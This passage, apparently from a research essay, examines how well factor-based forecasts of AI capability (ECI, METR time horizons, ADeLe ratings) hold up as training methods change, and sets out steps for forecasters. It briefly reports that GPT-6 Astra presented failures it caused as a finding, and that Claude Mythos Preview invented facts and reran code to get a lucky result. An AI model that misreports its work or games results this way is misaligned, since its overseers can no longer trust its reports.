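- Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) asks for the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, whose identity is secret. Models have improved at it.
- MirrorCode asks models to write large software packages from scratch. They do nearly as well in little-used programming languages as in popular ones.
- Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure game. They play it reasonably well at first but show little sign of improving over repeated games.
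- In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation explained why models were scoring so low on the foundation's unfamiliar games. He said that developers had trained them very heavily for coding. Some models mistook the game for Battleships or Pac-Man and couldn't shake the idea.

The mystery game and MirrorCode count against a pure many-abilities hypothesis, but the transfer they show may be limited. Pretraining text probably contains a lot about any well-known game, and much of programming is the same in every language. The Earthborne Rangers result suggests that learning from experience has not improved along with the other abilities. Kamradt's examples come from a foundation that set out to show what models still can't do, so they are weak evidence of how models perform on a typical unfamiliar task. Burnham suspects that this kind of bias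 is more widespread, because benchmarks that the best models fail tend to attract attention.

### Shared pretraining as a common cause

Abilities can improve together even if they are separate and developers don't target each one. Krakauer points out that the internet text models have in common could produce the correlations without any shared mechanism. Another trillion words of training text adds more law, chemistry and code, so a model can improve at all three even if it learns each subject separately.

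This makes a mixed answer plausible, in which pretraining supplies a broad common factor and post-training adds gains that spread only to related skills. If so, a skill that developers don't train directly should improve when they build a better base model, but much less when they change only the post-training. The evidence from earlier sections fits this fairly well, since the first component rises with pretraining compute while maths training does little for instruction following.

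The mixture could also change over time. Epoch AI considers it possible that reinforcement learning has crossed a threshold and now improves everything at once, as pretraining did around the time of GPT-3. If so, post-training would also be a common cause.

### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

Burnham suggests finding an unusual skill, building an uncontaminated benchmark for it, and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. A positive correlation would also be ambiguous, because shared pretraining could produce it even if no single ability underlies the scores.

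A developer could run a cleaner test by making 40 copies of one base model, choosing 40 skills, and training each copy on a random half of the skills with the same amount of compute. Because the skills are assigned at random, budgets can't create the correlations. If the untrained skills improved in proportion to their loadings, that would support the one-ability hypothesis. If they didn't improve, that would support many abilities. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger base models would show how much comes from pretraining.

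Outsiders could do this with small open models, but not with the leading ones, because outsiders don't have access to those base models and training records. Even a developer would struggle to find skills that never appear in its pretraining text.

Outsiders can also compare rich and poor developers. If abilities are separate, a developer with little money should fall furthest behind in the fields it neglects. Epoch AI asks whether this is already happening with openly available models, whose developers may concentrate on coding and a few other popular fields. A secret benchmark like the mystery game helps too, because developers can't prepare for it specifically. But Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt, example positions or transcripts, so other researchers can't judge how different the game is from anything in the models' training.

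## How well have factor-based forecasts held for later models and untested tasks?

Forecasts of later models' scores on a familiar test have held up fairly well, with typical errors of about eight to ten percentage points. Forecasts for new kinds of task have been much less reliable. Two models with almost the same ECI can differ by 17 points on real office work. By one estimate, projections from the ECI overstate by more than thirtyfold the length of tasks that AI agents can reliably finish inside AI companies. But most of these errors seem to come from assuming that two kinds of task are equally hard for AI, and such errors could occur even if the factor structure had never changed.

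### Later models on familiar tests

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting how the best models of the near future would score. Two methods went straight from release date or pretraining compute to a benchmark score. The other four first predicted a single measure of general capability:

$$z = c\,x + d \qquad\qquad y = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

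Here $x$ is the release date or the logarithm of compute, $z$ is the capability measure, $y$ is the benchmark score, and the other letters are fitted constants. For $z$, they used either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

One test of the methods used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, sorted by release date and split into four groups. The formulas were fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

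| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the general factor as an intermediate step cut the error of forecasts based on release date by about a third. But few of the models were the best available at the time, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

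In another test, Pimpale and colleagues had the formula predict each new model's benchmark score from its actual position on the first component. The typical error was still 6.8 points. This test covered all the later models, not just the best ones, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the error would probably have remained even if a forecaster had known exactly how capable the next models would be.

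A better statistical model might make these forecasts more accurate. Kearns's model treats size as a separate influence on several capabilities and allows for measurement error. It predicted scores outside the data used to fit it more accurately than observational scaling laws did. We can't learn much about reasoning models from either comparison, because both used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025.

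### A dated forecast for SWE-bench Verified

Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% for models in a simple agent set-up and 87% for models in the best set-ups, which use more elaborate tools and prompts. They based these forecasts on Elo ratings because they didn't have all the benchmark scores for the leading models. The forecasts therefore test how well a single number predicts later scores, but not how well the first component does.

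The best scores had reached nearly 80% by late November 2025, according to *The November Revolution*, a self-published account of that month's model releases. In their higher forecast, Pimpale and colleagues expected 87% in January 2026 and 90% around March. Their formula makes the log-odds of success rise in a straight line, and extending that line backwards gives 80% in about September or October 2025, so the forecast was roughly two months early. The reported scores don't test the lower forecast directly, because companies choose their own set-ups.

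An error of two months is small, especially since Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their formulas almost entirely to models without reasoning training. They had warned that reasoning models might improve faster than predicted. However, two errors may have partly cancelled out, because models may have improved faster than expected while elaborate set-ups added less than expected.

Some of their other forecasts were too imprecise to be much of a test. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, they expected AI agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

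### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon also summarises a model in one number. In its usual form, a model's chance of finishing a task that takes people $t$ hours is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $h$ is the length of task that the model finishes half the time, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the same as the ECI formula, with human working time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. It assumes that two tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for an AI model, even if one has a clear right answer and the other calls for judgement.

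Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

That result tests an earlier forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The longest horizon measured at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But the November figure is close to the 24 hours she originally predicted.

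The forecast looked too low in March and about right in November partly because METR changed its tasks. The old tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 implies that the best model a year earlier had a horizon of about 2.7 hours, half of what the old tasks gave for Opus 4.5. The new tasks therefore probably give shorter horizons for the same models. An earlier revision of the task set, reported in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

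### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own employees do, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Graders check the output by hand against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements in October. The two models' ECI scores were only two points apart in Lee's comparison, so a forecast that they would do about equally well would have been correct.

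The same forecast failed a month later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which again averaged 65%, although their ECI scores were about equal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

A gap of 17 points isn't unusual for the ECI, though. Ho and colleagues found that its formula's predictions of benchmark scores are typically off by about ten points. If the errors for two models are independent, models with the same ECI will typically differ by about 14 points on any one benchmark. The Epoch AI result therefore shows that the index is imprecise, but isn't good evidence that the relation between the index and other skills has changed.

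The models' mistakes help explain why ordinary benchmarks might not predict these scores. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A coding benchmark can test whether an experiment runs, but usually not whether its results are meaningful. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

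The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes sense for measuring what is left to automate, but it makes progress look slower than it is.

### Other tests of work

Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch AI's test doesn't carry over to every test of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. A forecast of this ranking based on Epoch AI's result would have wrongly put Fable ahead of Astra.

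On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work on freelance projects such as animation and architecture. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives acceptance rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. On the ECI, Fable 5 was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Even if acceptance rose as steeply with the ECI as ARC-AGI scores do, the difference in acceptance rates would require an ECI gap of about five points. The standard GPT-5.5 may have a lower ECI than the Pro version, which would shrink the discrepancy.

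New questions can change the order of models even when the type of work stays the same. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations, extended GDPval, a public benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. These are the scores of five models:

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
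| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 scores lowest of the five models on the public version and highest on the extension. Training aimed at the public benchmark could explain this, but so could a difference in difficulty or grading between the versions. The five models also score within eight points of one another on both versions, and rankings are unstable within such a narrow range.

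### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November report included some research tasks that can't be checked quickly and objectively, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

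This is what you'd expect if reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that a program can check. But models are improving at the judgement tasks too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models had been clearly below it. A general factor could still be raising performance on both kinds of task, with the judgement tasks starting from a lower level. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet say whether the gap is growing.

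OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal data that the company's agents succeeded without human help on 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Serving code had the lower success rate even though benchmarks cover software heavily and a program can check much of this code. The contrast between coding and judgement is therefore too simple to explain where forecasts fail.

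OpenAI also grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two groups:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling a task's length lowered the success rate only from 46% to 35%. On METR's curve with that slope, the success rate would fall from 79% to 25% if tasks became 39 times as long. So the kind of task may matter as much as a very large difference in length, although monitoring tasks may also be shorter than serving tasks.

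The slow decline with length resembles what Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) found in a broader study of work. Workers made more than 17,000 evaluations covering over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. AI performance improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of the sudden gains on small groups of tasks that METR's results suggest.

### Are projected horizons 33 times too long?

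In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons at an 80% success rate and compared them with the horizons that AI companies report from their own work. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the one for tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for tasks inside Google. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier.

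The calculation has two steps, and either could be wrong. The first converts the ECI into a METR horizon, using a relation fitted to models that have both. The second assumes that a METR horizon also applies to work inside a company.

The first step looks unreliable for the newest models. In another comparison, Naam projected that the best models would have a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than that, often several times shorter. Naam's projection was therefore probably too long even for METR's own tasks, unless unreleased models were far ahead of public ones.

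The 33-fold comparison is fairer because it uses OpenAI's own models. Naam's ratios imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, which would put the matched projection between six and seven hours. That is plausible for METR's tasks, so most of the 33-fold gap seems to come from the second step.

Four differences between the sets of tasks could produce such a gap without any error in the ECI:

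- **Selection.** METR chooses tasks that it can score, while OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever they need done. They may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability for this reason.
- **The meaning of success.** OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish without human intervention. A researcher might step in to change the goal or save time, even if the agent would eventually have succeeded.
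- **Timing.** METR times human testers, while OpenAI estimates the effort a task would take. If testers who are new to a problem need three times as long as an experienced researcher, METR will count a two-hour job as a six-hour one.
- **Impossible tasks.** Some requests may be impossible as written or depend on information the agent doesn't have. If that is true of a fifth of the tasks, no agent can reach 80% at any length.

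The choice of an 80% success rate also makes a large difference. To estimate roughly how much, we can treat OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
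| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure for 80% is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But at 50%, the internal horizon is more than two hours, and even METR's highest figure of 27 hours is only about 12 times as long. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If 15% of the assigned tasks were impossible, the agents' 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would double to 34 minutes.

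The growth rates differ even more. Naam concludes that real-world capability is growing much more slowly than forecasts predict, and the 80% horizon does seem to have barely grown. But the 50% horizon grew fast enough to double every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, perhaps because they fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with capability.

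Naam is right that a projected horizon is a poor guide to the length of task a company can safely leave to an agent. OpenAI said in September that its agents could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, yet in October they failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they were given. This doesn't show that the general factor has stopped predicting performance, because internal research could follow the same factor with a higher difficulty and a gentler slope in the ECI formula than METR's tasks. A forecast that used the values for METR's tasks would then still fail.

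### Did Anthropic's progress really double?

METR also used a version of the ECI to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

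A change in the mix of skills could produce this result. Suppose half the benchmarks in an index test maths and software, the other half test other skills, and scores in both groups used to rise by one unit a year. If maths and software speed up to 2.8 units a year and the rest stay at one, the average rises by 1.9 units a year, almost double the earlier rate, even though progress on half the benchmarks hasn't accelerated.

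Some evidence supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three measures that focus on programming and maths, which developers have targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, although there was too little early data to rule one out. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own version of the index. METR also says overfitting to benchmarks could have raised its estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check which skills improved.

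Anthropic's models have also improved on work that a program can't score. Fable 5's acceptance rate on the Remote Labor Index was almost double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%, and Fable 5.2 had a clear lead on Epoch AI's work tasks. These results make it unlikely that the gains were confined to maths and code. But they don't show that other skills accelerated, because neither test has a long enough record from before October 2025.

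The figure of 1.9 also depends on the ECI's units, because the index's S-shaped formula determines how much capability counts as one point. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but place the newest ones closer together, which would reduce the apparent acceleration.

Forecasters have already acted on the acceleration, so it matters how general it is. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from that guess that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If the index rose mainly because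 of maths and code, they may have revised their forecasts too much.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues from the same report that the index understates some gains, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in the useful research work that AI can do. This is compatible with Naam's finding that agents do much worse on internal tasks than the ECI suggests. Someone still has to check and correct the work of a model that meets 90% of a task's requirements, but a model that meets all of them can take the task over. A small rise in the index can therefore make a model much more useful once it is close to that point, as happened with Epoch AI's charts.

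## How should a forecaster use an old factor structure after training methods change?

A forecaster can keep an old factor structure after training methods change, but should first check it against new models' scores and correct whatever has shifted. The eight steps below explain how. The main alternative is to predict success from a task's demands, which avoids some of the problems with correlations but has others.

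### Step 1: Keep tests that old and new models can both take

Comparing models from two eras requires benchmarks that have scores from both eras and still separate the models, which gets harder as scores approach 100%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope in the ECI formula, one extra ECI point adds 5.2 percentage points to the expected score of a model at 50%, 1.7 percentage points at 90%, and 0.4 at 98%.

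Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so once a new training method has arrived, it's too late to look for tests that can compare old and new models. In April 2026, for example, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's internal version of the ECI were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which left the model's score very uncertain. It is safer to run each new, harder benchmark on older models straight away, before developers withdraw those models.

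The test conditions should match too. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate an AI agent's chance of completing a coding task as

$$p = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the ability of the language model, $\theta_s$ is the contribution of its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions), and $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty. If only the new models get a better scaffold, the gain will look like an effect of training.

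### Step 2: Remove the time trend before comparing loadings

A shared time trend inflates correlations between benchmarks, so the forecaster should fit each benchmark's scores against release date, using a separate line for each era, and analyze the differences from the fitted lines. Suppose capability grows by 6 ECI points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two more, which are roughly the rates Epoch AI found for ordinary and reasoning models. A single straight line would make models at both ends of the period look 4 points too strong and those in the middle 4 points too weak. Because every benchmark would share this error, it would create false correlations between them.

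Separate lines also remove the average difference between eras, so the adjusted scores are useful only for comparing loadings. The forecaster needs the original scores to compare intercepts and make the forecast.

### Step 3: Compare loadings and intercepts between eras

Changed loadings distort the predicted gaps between new models, while changed intercepts make the predictions for those models too high or too low overall. When there are too few new models to estimate loadings, the forecaster can provisionally keep the old ones and check whether the intercepts have changed.

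Answers to individual questions can help locate a change. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a method that uses "anchor" questions to put two language versions of a test on a common scale, then identifies other questions that are unusually easy or hard in one language for models of the same ability. A forecaster could compare training eras in the same way. If new models did better than expected on multiple-choice questions but not on written answers, practice with the multiple-choice format would be a likely cause.

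The check is also more useful when the forecaster knows how often it raises false alarms. Anthropic refitted its index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. If so, an apparent break today would be weak evidence of a real change.

### Step 4: Inspect the residuals by skill

In the earlier example with five benchmarks, new training raised two of them by 2 standard deviations, and the inferred general factor rose by 0.85. That rise predicts a gain of 0.76 on every benchmark, so the residuals (actual minus predicted) are +1.24 for the two trained benchmarks and −0.76 for the other three.

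The old models' residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.39, so a single residual of −0.76 could be chance. But if 20 independent new models average −0.76, that average is more than eight standard errors from zero, and a general improvement would not produce that pattern.

The forecast for the untested skill depends heavily on which benchmarks the forecaster keeps:

| Benchmarks used | Inferred rise in the factor | Forecast rise in the skill | Typical error if nothing had shifted |
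|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| The three untrained ones | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The trained pair | 1.99 | 1.59 | 0.65 |

Dropping the trained pair gives the correct forecast of zero and hardly increases the usual margin of error. But the margins in the last column are almost identical, so the forecaster can't use them to decide which forecast to believe and needs outside knowledge, such as what the developers trained on.

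### Step 5: Use a domain score where residuals share a sign

If the residuals for the tests in one field are all positive or all negative, a separate score for that field will probably predict related skills better. If the trained pair are coding tests, 1.59 may be the best of the three forecasts for a third coding test, provided that the training improved coding and not just performance on those two tests. Zero is a more sensible forecast for a law exam.

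Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to calculate such a score. The analyst keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates the model's capability using only the tests in one field. Suppose a model has a general ECI of 155 and a maths score of 160. On a maths benchmark with a difficulty of 158 and a slope of 0.21, the general score predicts a result of 35%, while the maths score predicts 60%.

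Some of these differences last long enough to help forecast the next model. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models had software scores above their general ECI. Their maths scores had been below their general ECI, but those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it. A forecaster should therefore re-estimate the adjustment with each release.

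Epoch AI's domain scores can't show which domain is improving fastest over the long run, because its method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Step 6: Widen the interval using errors from earlier changes of method

The usual margin of error assumes that old relations still hold. To find out how far off forecasts can be after training methods change, the forecaster can take each earlier change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, fit the formula to data from before the change, and record how far its predictions missed the results of later models.

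In the five-benchmark example, the typical error without the trained pair is 0.64. If earlier changes in method typically added an independent error of 0.5, the combined error is $\sqrt{0.64^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.81$, and a 90% interval widens from 1.05 to 1.3 standard deviations each way.

Even that may be too narrow, because there have been only a few such changes. With errors from three changes, a 90% range for the next error should extend 2.35 times the typical past error each way, not the usual 1.64 (assuming the errors are normally distributed around zero).

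A forecaster still needs this step after resampling the benchmarks. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting its index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of its benchmarks. This resampling shows how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks, but it can't reveal a change that none of the benchmarks detect.

### Step 7: Test a small sample of the target task

If new training raises every familiar benchmark, the residuals can look normal even though the untested skill hasn't improved. Even a small direct test of that skill can reveal this.

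Suppose a forecaster expects a model to complete 60% of a set of tasks, with a standard error of 15 points. The model then completes 18 of 40 tasks drawn at random, or 45%, with a standard error of about 8 points. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives the sample more than three times the weight of the forecast, and the combined estimate is 48%, with a standard error of 7 points.

Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks at $350 to $500, so testing one on 40 similar tasks would cost about $30 to $40.

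### Step 8: Refit when enough new models have scores

Once enough new models have taken the target test, the forecaster can estimate new parameters for the benchmarks that changed. They can keep the old parameters for the stable benchmarks so that old and new models stay on the same scale.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a trigger for refitting their boundaries, which 98% of models should stay below. A new kind of training recipe would show up as too many models above a boundary. If the boundary still held, about two of 100 independent new models should exceed it, and the chance of eight or more doing so would be about one in a thousand. Refitting can change the scores of old models, so the forecaster should save the earlier version to check old forecasts fairly.

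### Predicting from what a task demands

All eight steps rely on correlations among tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate what each question requires and find out how much of each requirement a model can handle. Their method, called ADeLe, has 18 demand scales that run from 0 to "5+":

- eleven for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds
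- five for areas of knowledge, such as natural science
- two for other sources of difficulty: how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person

GPT-4o used written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

The researchers then estimate a model's ability on each scale:

1. For each level of the demand, select the questions on which no other demand is higher.
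2. Calculate the share of those questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve through the shares. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it would succeed half the time.

For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. If a benchmark's designers added thousands of harder questions, the model's average score would fall, but this estimate should stay about the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on other models' scores, so it can't change when developers train those models differently.

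Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each model, which estimates the model's chance of success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Training the predictor requires the model's results on the rated questions, but it doesn't require any model's results on the target task, as the observational scaling laws and the ECI do.

### How well the ratings predict unfamiliar tasks

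The table gives the predictor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a question the model solved above one it failed.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Weighted average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

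The ratings help predict success on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the question text alone. It did as well as the ratings-based predictor on familiar tasks but averaged only 0.69 on new benchmarks.

The predictor's accuracy fell most for reasoning models, the newest kind in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of very hard questions, and o1 did answer 84% of the questions correctly. But the predictor's accuracy would also fall if reasoning training had helped much more with some tasks than with others with the same ratings. The published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

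### The case against factor analysis, and a reply

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI research has neither. As evidence, it notes that different studies have found three factors, one factor or two components. The team also finds it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities while describing their strengths as very uneven.

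The point about a stable population is sound, and it is the reason to check an old structure. The charge of inconsistency is weaker, because a general factor can exist alongside specific factors, which can make a model's strengths very uneven.

ADeLe's 18 scales may not represent 18 separate abilities either. Zhou and colleagues got comparable predictions from six of them. For the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried other taxonomies, including one that teachers use to classify learning goals. The ADeLe Team concludes that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts results.

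The method also assumes that its levels measure difficulty consistently. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes rubrics designed so that doubling a demand halves the log-odds of success. That can't hold for every level, because halving positive log-odds never makes them negative, so a model that started with a chance of success above 50% would never fall below it. The paper instead recalibrates the levels using estimates of how many people worldwide could answer each question.

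A more serious assumption is that two tasks with the same ratings are equally hard for a given model. This resembles measurement invariance, but it compares tasks instead of groups of models. New training can make the assumption false. Suppose two puzzles get the same ratings, including level 4 for logical reasoning, but a developer has trained a model on thousands of puzzles like the first. The model may solve the first and fail the second. The scale for unusual tasks only partly addresses this problem, because it estimates how likely a task is to appear in sources such as websites and textbooks, and a developer's private training tasks may not appear in any of them.

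ADeLe is also out of date for the strongest models. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since March 2025, and the first version has few questions at the highest level.

A forecaster can combine the two approaches. Ge and colleagues estimate agents' abilities from past results, then predict a new task's difficulty from its description, reference solution, tests and code. This works for tasks that no agent has tried, but not for a language model that is missing from the data. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary questions, using several abilities instead of one. With either method, forecasters still need to check new models directly.

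### When only a direct test will do

Developers should not use a forecast based on other tests to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability. If the forecast is too low, they may release the model without enough protection. Forecasts are also least reliable for abilities that earlier models almost entirely lacked.

Direct testing has to use the version of a model that people will receive, on tasks hard enough to show its limits. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) on tests that mostly measured the ability to exploit software flaws. Early comparisons had missed much of its lead over GPT-5.5 because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated and some evaluators had tested an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

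Direct evidence can also show that a model is less capable than its scores suggest. Mythos Preview passed most of the thresholds in Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, but Anthropic concluded that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic based this judgement mainly on extensive use of the model in daily work, where it invented facts and reran identical code to get a better result by chance.

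A model's failure on a direct test is reassuring only if the evaluators gave it enough time, suitable tools and several attempts. Outside partners who tested Mythos Preview on AI research had too little time for some long tasks, and Anthropic treated their results as a lower bound.
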